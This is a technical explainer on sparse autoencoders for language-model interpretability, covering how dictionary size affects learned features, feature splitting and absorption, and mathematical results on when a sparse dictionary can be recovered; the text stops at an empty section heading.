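# How dictionary size shapes the features that sparse autoencoders find

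## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its expansion factor sets

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that people can make sense of individual entries, which they cannot do with the raw numbers. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers choose the number of dictionary entries before training and often state it as an expansion factor, which is the number of entries divided by the number of dimensions in the activity. SAEs with different expansion factors learn different entries from the same network.

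### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of n activations is a vector, or a point in n-dimensional space. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector that passes from one layer to the next (the residual stream) has 768 entries. In a vector computed inside a layer, each entry may be the output of a single unit, called a neuron.

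Interpreting such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", whether or not anyone has located it. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled for "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and conceded that this definition was slightly circular.

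Elhage and colleagues describe each feature as having its own direction in activation space, and an activation vector as the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Using almost perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. To find out when a network would store extra features despite this interference, they trained tiny networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out as a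 pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a small calculation to show why it helps if features are rarely active. Take three unit directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, then reading the vector along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, and no procedure can distinguish the result from an input with no active features. This kind of interference is rare when each feature is rarely active.

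Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what carries over from such toy models to real networks. But *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) later found strong superposition in four families of open language models. The models' loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to their dimension, as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. The paper starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. These results don't show how many features a given layer holds.

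If a layer holds more features than its n dimensions, a method that returns at most n directions, such as principal component analysis, cannot give each feature its own direction. The dictionary then has to be overcomplete, meaning that it has more entries than the space has dimensions. The technique for learning such dictionaries is older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, searched for sparse descriptions of natural images and obtained small oriented patches much like the preferred stimuli of cells in the visual cortex. They took up the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, reported that new types of dictionary element appear as the dictionary grows toward ten times overcompleteness.

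### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE with m dictionary entries turns an activation vector x of length n into m non-negative numbers and then back into a vector of length n:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc gives a score for x, the bias b_enc shifts the score, and the function σ (a ReLU in the simplest design) sets negative scores to zero. The right-hand formula is the decoder, whose output x̂ is the reconstruction. Written out, it is a sum:

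$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where dᵢ, the i-th column of W_dec, is a decoder direction. One row of the encoder with its bias, together with the matching decoder direction, makes up a latent. The word keeps two things apart: a latent is something that the SAE has learned, and it may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. A latent is active on an input when fᵢ(x) is above zero, and the number of active latents is called L0, usually averaged over many inputs.

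Training adjusts all of these weights to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. S measures how far the description is from sparse, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of S relative to that error. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty for S, which is the sum of the latents' activations, because the more natural choice, a count of the active latents, gives no gradient to train on.

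An L1 penalty depends on how strongly latents activate as well as how many are active, so it shrinks the activations. Suppose a single latent with a unit-length decoder direction should be active at strength a*. Minimising (a* − a)² + λa gives a = a* − λ/2, so the latent is too weak by λ/2 whenever it is active. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues held the decoder directions to unit length to prevent this.

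The TopK design has no sparsity penalty. For each input, it keeps the k highest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing k. Without a penalty, nothing pushes the remaining activations downward. However, every input gets k latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical phrase. A later variant, BatchTopK, fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch and lets the number for each input vary.

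### What the expansion factor fixes and what it leaves open

The expansion factor is m/n, the number of latents divided by the dimension of the input activations. For GPT-2 small, with n = 768, a dictionary of 98,304 latents has an expansion factor of 98,304 / 768 = 128. With 768 latents the factor is 1 and the dictionary is not overcomplete. The number of latents for a given factor depends on n, so a factor of 8 gives 6,144 latents for GPT-2 small but 4,096 for the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied.

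The expansion factor sets how many latents an SAE has, which is separate from how many are active on a given input. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, all with the same sparsity penalty, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Across that 128-fold range, the average number of latents active per token (L0) stayed between 35 and 44. The share of latents active on a typical token therefore fell from about one in 22 in the smallest SAE to about one in 2,240 in the largest.

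Some of an SAE's latents may be dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Once a latent stops activating, it receives little or no training signal, so it tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and TopK designs often add a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90% of a very large dictionary can be dead, according to the results that Shi and colleagues collect. One SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live. The nominal expansion factor can therefore be nearly three times what it would be if only live latents were counted.

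Researchers choose m, while the number of features in the network is unknown. Shi and colleagues use separate symbols for the two. An expansion factor of 128 therefore does not mean that GPT-2 small represents 128 features per dimension.

### Why the dictionary is not a basis

Papers often call the decoder directions an "overcomplete basis", which is a contradiction in the mathematical sense. The vectors of a basis are linearly independent, so every vector in the space has exactly one set of coordinates. More than n directions in n dimensions cannot be independent, so a vector has many decompositions.

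If the three directions at 120° are w₁, w₂ and w₃, they sum to zero, so the vector 2w₁ equals (2 + t)w₁ + tw₂ + tw₃ for every value of t. Activations cannot be negative, so t must be zero or greater. All of these descriptions reconstruct the vector perfectly, and only sparsity selects t = 0. At t = 0, one latent is active and the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. At any higher t, three latents are active and the penalty is proportional to 2 + 3t. With 98,304 directions in 768 dimensions there is far more freedom, since an exact reconstruction imposes 768 equations on 98,304 unknowns.

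Finding the sparsest solution to such a system exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. An SAE's encoder approximates the solution with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage because the network doesn't solve NP-hard problems when it uses its own activations, so a stronger solver might recover features that the network cannot access.

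The example took the directions as given, but in training the SAE learns its decoder directions together with its activations. A larger dictionary has room for more specialised directions, so the sparsest description of the same vector x may change with dictionary size.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues saw this happen with base64, a scheme that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents (expansion factor 1) had one latent for base64, apparently active on every token of such strings. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents (factor 8), three latents together covered these strings. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. Its pattern looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg",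 which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. The replacement of one broad latent in a small SAE by several narrower ones in a larger SAE is called feature splitting.

There is some evidence that the split between digits and letters exists in the network and not only in the dictionary. The latent for digits supports a digit as the next token much less than the latent for letters does. This is correct, because the model's tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the split follows a real difference in what the model predicts. Other splits need their own evidence, since splitting can lower an SAE's loss even where the data contain no finer features.

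A person can still describe the latents that this kind of splitting produces. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give another harmless case, with one latent for tokens that begin with capital L and another for tokens that begin with lowercase l. Their main finding is less benign. They looked for latents that track a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". As a classifier, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. But it did not activate on the token "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

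Chanin and colleagues then checked that latent 1085 represents the first letter of "short" in place of latent 6510. Its decoder direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510, but on "short" it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much. Deleting latent 1085 on that token damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, deleting the latent no longer caused this damage. They call this feature absorption: a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one already represents the general feature, which saves one active latent. A person who looks only at the inputs where latent 6510 is active will find words beginning with S and no sign that "short" is an exception. The causal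 test covered one pair of latents, but a broader measurement found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

### The question of canonical units

Bricken and colleagues interpreted feature splitting optimistically. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if dictionary size were unlimited. These features would often lie in tight clusters, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, the expansion factor sets the level of detail, so its exact value matters little and a small dictionary is a usable summary of a large one.

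Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is no alternative set, complete means that no feature is missing, and atomic means that no unit can be divided into smaller ones. A dictionary can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a list of every coloured shape in a picture book might be complete but not atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". They conclude that no single dictionary size yields a canonical set, though they studied only two language models and no SAEs of the largest sizes.

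The disagreement is about whether dictionaries approach a canonical set as m grows or only describe the same activations more finely. Reconstruction error cannot settle this, because it should fall with size in either case. If the conjecture is right, the latents should eventually stabilize, so that a latent in a sufficiently large SAE reappears in every larger one and further capacity goes unused or produces duplicates. If it is wrong, latents should keep dividing and recombining as m grows.

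## Mathematical results on when a dictionary can be recovered

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover the true features. Mathematicians have studied an idealized version of this problem, in which true features exist by assumption and every data vector x equals Az exactly. The M columns of the matrix A are the true feature directions in n dimensions, and the code z is k-sparse, meaning it has at most k nonzero entries. They ask whether someone who sees only the data can work out A and the codes.

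Dictionary recovery involves three separate claims. The code is unique if, for a given A, only one k-sparse z produces x. The dictionary is unique if no essentially different A explains the whole dataset with k-sparse codes. The third claim is that training finds the dictionary, which may never happen even if the dictionary is unique.

### When a sparse code is unique

Earlier work had studied pairs of orthogonal bases. In *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, Donoho and Elad (2003) looked for the sparsest code in a general dictionary. Whether that code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. The three directions at 120° in the previous section have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but the three sum to zero.

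If the spark is above 2k, every k-sparse code is unique. Suppose that two different k-sparse codes z and z′ gave the same vector. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns would be dependent. A spark above 2k rules this out. With the three directions at 120°, the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. Indeed w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so one vector has a code with two entries and another code with one. (An SAE whose activations cannot be negative could not use the second code, so for SAEs the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.)

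In n dimensions the spark is at most n + 1, so k can be at most n/2, or 384 for GPT-2 small. Almost every matrix reaches the maximum spark, but checking whether a particular matrix has a spark above 2k is NP-hard. Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length columns. Any set of S columns is independent if μ(S − 1) is below 1, so k-sparse codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) is below 1. For the directions at 120°, μ is 1/2 and the test correctly gives k = 1. For large dictionaries, the test greatly underestimates the largest k for which codes are unique. Among 98,304 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest inner product is roughly 0.23, so the test covers only k = 1 and k = 2, while the SAE of that size that Leask and colleagues studied had dozens of active latents per token.

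The restricted isometry property also covers imperfect reconstruction. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Az\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every z with at most a given number of nonzero entries. If it holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, then k-sparse codes are unique. They are also stable, because the distance between two codes is at most 1/√(1 − δ) times the distance between the vectors they produce. Two codes that reconstruct almost the same vector must then be almost the same code. Random matrices have this property with high probability once n exceeds a constant times k log(M/k).

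### When the dictionary is unique

Data can determine a dictionary only up to the order and scale of its columns. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, begin with k = 1, where each data vector is a multiple of one column. If the data include one vector for each column of A, and another dictionary B, also with M columns, describes them all with 1-sparse codes, then each column of A is a multiple of some column of B. Two columns of A cannot be multiples of the same column of B, because they would be parallel and A would have a spark of 2. Each column of A therefore matches a different column of B, so B is a reordered and rescaled copy of A.

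For larger k, the argument compares subspaces. If k = 2, data vectors that combine "blue" with "square" lie in one plane, and those that combine "blue" with "circle" lie in another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "blue". Another dictionary might describe different parts of one plane with different pairs of its columns, but with enough data in each plane, some pair must describe enough points to span the plane.

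Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved uniqueness from k + 1 samples for each possible set of k columns. They assumed that any other dictionary that fits the samples also has a spark above 2k and that its codes are as varied as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer assumed only that the other dictionary has M columns and k-sparse codes. If the nonzero coefficients are random, the same number of samples suffices with probability one.

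That number grows very quickly. With 70 columns and k = 3 there are 54,740 possible sets, so the theorem requires 218,960 samples. With 768 columns and k = 40 there are about 10⁶⁷ sets, far more than any text corpus could contain. The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, and learning may need far fewer. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that the data need not include every set, as long as the sets that contain each column have only that column in common. It also proves that when the data are noisy, the error in the columns grows at most in proportion to the noise.

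### Whether training finds it

Even when the dictionary is unique, an algorithm can fail to find it because the error has many local minima. K-SVD, a popular algorithm, tries to minimise this error by alternating between finding sparse codes and updating the dictionary column by column. Schnass (2013), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, proved that, in the limit of unlimited data, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the error if its directions cover the space evenly and the coefficients within each code fall off fast enough. Training that starts near the true dictionary could then settle there, but the theorem doesn't show that training from a random start would come near it.

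Schnass also gives an example in which the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. The true directions are perpendicular, each data vector combines two of them at equal strength with random signs, and the learned code is allowed only one active entry. If one direction, u₂, is tilted slightly towards another, u₁, vectors that contain both with the same sign are closer to the tilted direction than to either original, so their error falls. Every other vector that contains u₂ can be coded using its other direction instead, with no increase in error. Mixing the two features therefore lowers the training error, purely because the code is allowed too few active entries.

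### A dictionary that is too large

All of these uniqueness results assume that the learned dictionary has M columns, but nobody knows M for a language model. Some limit on size is necessary because a dictionary with one column per data vector would describe any dataset with 1-sparse codes. Garfinkle and Hillar extended their theorem to a learned dictionary with m columns, where m is somewhat larger than M. Such a dictionary contains at least M − (r − 1)(m − M) of the true columns, where r is the number of different sets in which each column occurs. If M is 100 and r is 2, a dictionary of 110 columns must contain at least 90 true ones, but the guaranteed number falls to zero at 200 columns. It falls faster when r is larger, so for k of 2 or more the theorem guarantees no true columns once the dictionary is twice the true size.

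In practice, extra columns can help. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, deliberately searched for dictionaries with more columns than the true one, which they call over-realized. Their experiment had 70 true directions in 50 dimensions, with three active in each of 300 training samples, and they learned dictionaries of 70 to 500 columns. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, they matched each true direction aᵢ to the closest learned direction bⱼ, ignoring sign, and averaged the squared distances:

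$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_{j}\,\min_{c=\pm1}\lVert a_i-c\,b_j\rVert^2$$

This distance fell as the learned dictionary grew beyond 70 columns, even though a perfect solution with 70 exists. Sulam and colleagues suggest that this is because the optimisation is difficult, and a search restricted to the true size may get stuck. The improvement stopped when the dictionaries became too large to train on 300 samples, but continued to larger sizes with more training data.

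The distance is zero whenever every true direction has an exact match, whatever the remaining columns contain, and adding columns to a dictionary never increases it. It therefore measures whether the true features are present, and a dictionary can score well even if most of its columns match no true feature. Sulam and colleagues give an algorithm that selects a dictionary of the original size from the larger one, and prove that it works if the columns are sufficiently incoherent. With a real network, however, the original size is unknown.

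They also related the distance to reconstruction error. If E is the expected error (half the squared difference between a sample and its reconstruction) with k active columns, the distance is at least 2E/k, so poor reconstruction rules out good recovery. For k = 1, the distance is also at most 4E, so good reconstruction implies good recovery. For larger k, their upper bound depends on how well a single column can approximate each sample, so low error with k columns no longer guarantees good recovery.

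### A dictionary that is too small

An SAE may well have fewer latents than the network has features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) study this case in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that a network's activations are exactly f(x) = Az(x) for every input x, where A has M columns and z(x) has at most K nonzero entries, all positive. They call these features atoms. Every dictionary in their theory, true or learned, must also satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property, so that its codes are unique.

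Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any other dictionary that describes f exactly, using m entries of which at most k are active. It assumes that the inputs are rich, which means roughly that every set of K atoms occurs together in enough different proportions. The other dictionary must then be the atoms themselves, up to order, in any of these cases:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

The atoms have M entries with up to K active, so the last two cases cannot occur. Every exact dictionary must allow at least K active entries, and one with fewer than M entries in total needs at least 2K active on some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that has a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk". Describing a tree alone then requires another word that cancels the sidewalk.

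The proof first uses richness to show that the span of any K atoms lies within the span of k entries of the other dictionary. If k is below 2K, any K atoms together use at most 2K − 1 of those entries. Any group of up to 2K atoms is independent, so it needs at least as many entries as it has atoms. Peng and colleagues show from these two facts that each atom can be assigned its own entry, so m is at least M.

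Theorem 1 concerns exact descriptions, which a small SAE cannot give. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with m < M entries and K active that only approximate the activations. The training error must be within a constant factor of the best possible at that size. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of atom i, meaning the probability that it is active on an input. Rank the atoms by prevalence, and let T(m) be the tail mass, which is the total prevalence of all atoms ranked below the m-th. The dictionary recovers atom i if

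$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant C that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs.

The condition comes from comparing two errors. A dictionary of the m most prevalent atoms makes errors only on inputs that contain a tail atom, so the best possible error is at most of the order of T(m). A dictionary that lacks atom i makes errors on many of the inputs where that atom occurs, so its error is of the order of pᵢ. When pᵢ is much larger than T(m), such a dictionary is too inaccurate to be near-optimal.

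Suppose that prevalence follows a power law, pᵢ = c·i^(−α), with α above 1. The tail mass is then about c·m^(1−α)/(α − 1), and the condition holds for a number of atoms that grows as m^(1−1/α). With α = 2, the tail mass is about c/m, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{i^2}\ge C\,\frac{c}{m}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad i\le\sqrt{m/C}$$

The largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues trained has 131,072 latents, so the square root of m is about 362. The theorem would guarantee 362 atoms if C were 1, and 36 if C were 100. Doubling the dictionary size increases the guaranteed number by only about 41%.

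Peng and colleagues call these "fairly weak guarantees", because the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks towards zero as m grows. They suggest that the bound is loose because it applies to every dictionary with low enough error and doesn't use the structure of the best ones. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

The theorem implies that the guaranteed atoms reappear in every larger dictionary, but it does not predict how many latents will persist in practice. For a dictionary of 4,096 latents, the same formula gives 64 atoms when C is 1, whereas Peng and colleagues found matches in every larger SAE for about 70% of the latents at that size. This high figure fits the theory, but a much lower one would also have been consistent with the theorem.

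### Parents and children

Theorem 2 requires that whenever one atom is active, each other atom has some minimum probability of being inactive. This fails for hierarchies, since a text about dogs is always a text about animals. Theorem 3 covers families of one parent atom and two child atoms, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A near-optimal dictionary of m latents recovers all three members of a family if the parent's prevalence is at least a constant times the tail mass beyond family number m/3. A parent feature that seems to vanish through splitting should therefore return in a large enough dictionary, and Peng and colleagues report some examples of this.

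Theorem 3 guarantees only that latents are active on the right inputs. Their directions may differ from the atoms' directions, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. If the child c is active only when the parent p is, then

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p+\lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c-\lambda a_p)$$

for any number λ. With λ = 1, the child latent's direction is "dog minus animal" in place of "dog", and the parent latent is stronger on dog texts to compensate. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, with the same latents active on the same inputs, so nothing in the training objective favours the true directions.

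Negative values of λ lead to absorption. With λ = −1, the child latent carries the sum of both directions and the parent latent's activation drops to z_p − z_c. If the two atoms are equally strong, this is zero and the parent latent is inactive on every dog text, much as the "starts with S" latent was inactive on "short". Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than its parent, because the parent latent would then need a negative activation, which an SAE cannot produce. Theorem 3 therefore depends on an assumption that removes the easiest route to absorption, and whether real features satisfy the assumption is an empirical question.

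### How far the assumptions hold

Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and have published proofs that a computer can check. It is uncertain whether a language model meets the theorems' assumptions.

Theorem 2 requires every input to have exactly K active atoms and the learned dictionary to use the same K. Nobody knows K for a real model, and it probably varies between inputs. Schnass's example shows that allowing too few active atoms can favour mixed directions even when the features are perpendicular. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, there was some leeway around the right value, so an exact match may matter less than the theorem suggests.

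The richness assumption of Theorem 1 is also strong. A model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs, so each combination of atoms occurs in finitely many proportions, which never satisfies the definition when K is above 1. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model with a continuous range of inputs. Also, no amount of data can separate two features that always occur together, and many sets of K features may never occur together in sensible text.

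SAE training also does not impose the isometry condition that the theorems place on learned dictionaries. For example, an SAE might have latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", where the last direction is the normalised sum of the other two. These three directions are linearly dependent, so the condition fails for K of 2 or more and the theorems do not apply. Yet the "blue square" latent helps reduce the sparsity penalty, because it replaces two active latents with one.

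The largest assumption is that atoms exist at all. Theorem 1 shows that if a sparse exact description exists and the inputs are rich, it is essentially the only efficient one. Peng and colleagues note that such a strong conclusion could be taken as evidence against this assumption, because SAEs with different random starting points learn different latents. They reply that, under the recovery principle, undersized SAEs can differ in many latents and still share the most prevalent atoms.

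### How many features fit, and how many an encoder can read

A limit on the number of features that n dimensions can hold would also limit the useful size of a dictionary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives such limits for two versions of the idea that networks store features linearly. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, as Elhage and colleagues described. Linear accessibility also requires each feature to have a fixed vector, called a probe, whose inner product with the activation gives the feature's value to within a small error ε.

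Classical results show that if any decoding method is allowed, a dimension of order k log(M/k) is enough for M features with at most k active. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding requires a dimension of at least order (k²/log k) log(M/k), and that order k² log M is enough. In a dimension of order k² log M, random directions can have pairwise inner products below ε/k, so k active features together disturb any reading by less than ε.

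The number of features, M, appears only inside a logarithm in both cases, so it can grow exponentially with the dimension. Capacity alone is therefore no reason to stop at an expansion factor of 8 or 128. Doubling the number of active features, k, roughly doubles the dimension required for unrestricted decoding but roughly quadruples it for linear decoding. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each probe does not help much. An SAE encoder has this form, so it may be unable to find some features in an activation vector that a slower solver could find.

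They also found that features can be readable even when their directions are not nearly perpendicular, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. For example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap if the probe for "cat" is perpendicular to the direction for "happy" and vice versa. A latent's encoder weights and decoder direction can therefore point in different directions without either being wrong.

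Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how much the encoder matters. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, which can be checked without knowing the true features. They proved that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. They also proved that two SAEs of the same size nearly agree if both reconstruct almost perfectly, the codes are varied enough, and restricted isometry holds for the combinations of latents that occur. This second proof assumes that the encoder can achieve such low error.

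To test this, they trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents each on artificial vectors made from 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions, and on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. They compared the usual TopK design with one that allows negative activations, then added a penalty that encourages restricted isometry, and finally added an encoder that refines its code in five steps. For each pair, they measured the overlap of active latents: the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. They did this first with the SAE's own encoder and then with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that builds up the code one dictionary entry at a time.

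| Design | Artificial data, own encoder | Artificial data, solver | Pythia-160M, own encoder | Pythia-160M, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On the artificial data, the SAEs with negative activations learned good dictionaries that their own encoders could not use well. With the same dictionaries, the solver reached an overlap of 0.914 and the encoders reached 0.487. The five-step encoder eliminated this difference. TopK did poorly partly because the true activations in the data could be negative. A TopK SAE needs two latents for each direction whose activation can be positive or negative, so 4,096 latents were too few.

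On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.166 for TopK to 0.148, but its separate runs agreed with each other less than those of any other design. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that runs with a more flexible encoder settle in different local minima. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations have no unique sparse description with 4,096 entries. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because they trained every SAE with the same dictionary size and 40 active latents.

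## Mathematical results on what extra latents are used for

The recovery theorems compare a learned dictionary with a true one. We can also study dictionary size by working out how much one more latent can lower the training loss, and what it must represent to do so. Sometimes the loss falls most when the new latent represents a feature that the dictionary lacks. At other times, it falls further when the latent represents a combination of features that already have latents, or a narrower piece of one feature. Which option is best depends on how features occur together, how common they are and how the SAE enforces sparsity.

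### Independent features that occur together

Suppose each picture in a book shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. Suppose also that a network has a unit-length direction for each of these six properties, that the directions are perpendicular, and that the activation vector for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. An SAE with six latents, one per property, reconstructs every picture with two active latents, while an SAE with nine latents, one per coloured shape, needs only one active latent.

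With the six latents, the L1 penalty for a picture is 1 + 1 = 2. The vector for a blue square has length √2, so a "blue square" latent with a unit-length decoder direction is active at √2, and the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the pictures perfectly, so the nine latents give the lower loss, although none of them represents "blue" or "square" alone. Learning such combined latents is called feature composition. If the color and shape directions have cosine similarity c, the penalty with composition is √(2 + 2c), which is lower than 2 unless the directions coincide.

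*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) credits Demian Till with an early version of this argument. Till argued in 2024 that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

An ordinary SAE encoder can compute these combinations. The "blue square" latent adds the readings for "blue" and "square", subtracts 1, and multiplies by √2, which gives √2 for a blue square and zero or less for every other picture. However, this calculation assumes fixed strengths. If some blues were vivid and others faint, the vectors for blue squares would point in many directions between "blue" and "square", and a single latent could not fit them all. A larger dictionary could then have separate latents for vivid and faint blue squares.

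Composition, where a single latent represents a combination of values, needs many latents. With four properties of ten values each, 40 latents can represent every value separately, but representing every combination takes 10,000. Using one latent per combination lowers the L1 penalty per input from 4 to 2.

When latents are scarce, using one for a combination of features can mean leaving another feature without a latent. Suppose the penalty coefficient λ is 0.1. A missing feature of unit strength adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, and a latent for it lowers this to about 0.1, a reduction of 0.9. A "blue square" latent lowers the loss by only about 0.59 × 0.1 = 0.059 whenever a blue square occurs, but it still reduces the average loss more if blue squares are more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. With λ at 0.3, they need to be only about four times as common. An SAE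 trained with an L1 penalty can therefore learn combinations of common features while it still lacks rare ones.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Two independent features can occur in three combinations: the first alone, the second alone, or both. Representing each combination with a single active latent therefore takes three latents. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so the only combinations are the parent alone or both together. Two latents are enough to represent these with one active per input, so absorption needs no extra latents.

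Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let p and c be perpendicular unit directions for the parent and child, both of strength 1, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption. The child latent's decoder direction is c + δp, and the parent latent's activation drops to 1 − δ when the child is present. The reconstruction stays exact, as in the earlier example of dogs and animals, and the two activations sum to 2 − δ. If parent and child occur together on a share q of inputs, the average penalty is qδ lower than it would be without absorption. The loss is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent latent is inactive on all of the child's inputs.

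Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which makes the saving look larger than it would be in an SAE with unit-length directions. With unit-length directions, the child latent has to be active at √(1 + δ²), so the penalty is

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This also keeps falling until δ = 1, but only from 2 to about 1.41. The decrease is the same as for a blue square because the absorbed child latent combines child and parent.

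Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE that had four latents for four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the child's latent represented the sum of both directions, and the parent's latent was inactive whenever the child was present. The other two latents stayed correct. Absorption can therefore occur even when the dictionary is exactly the right size.

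### Which pairs of latents can coexist

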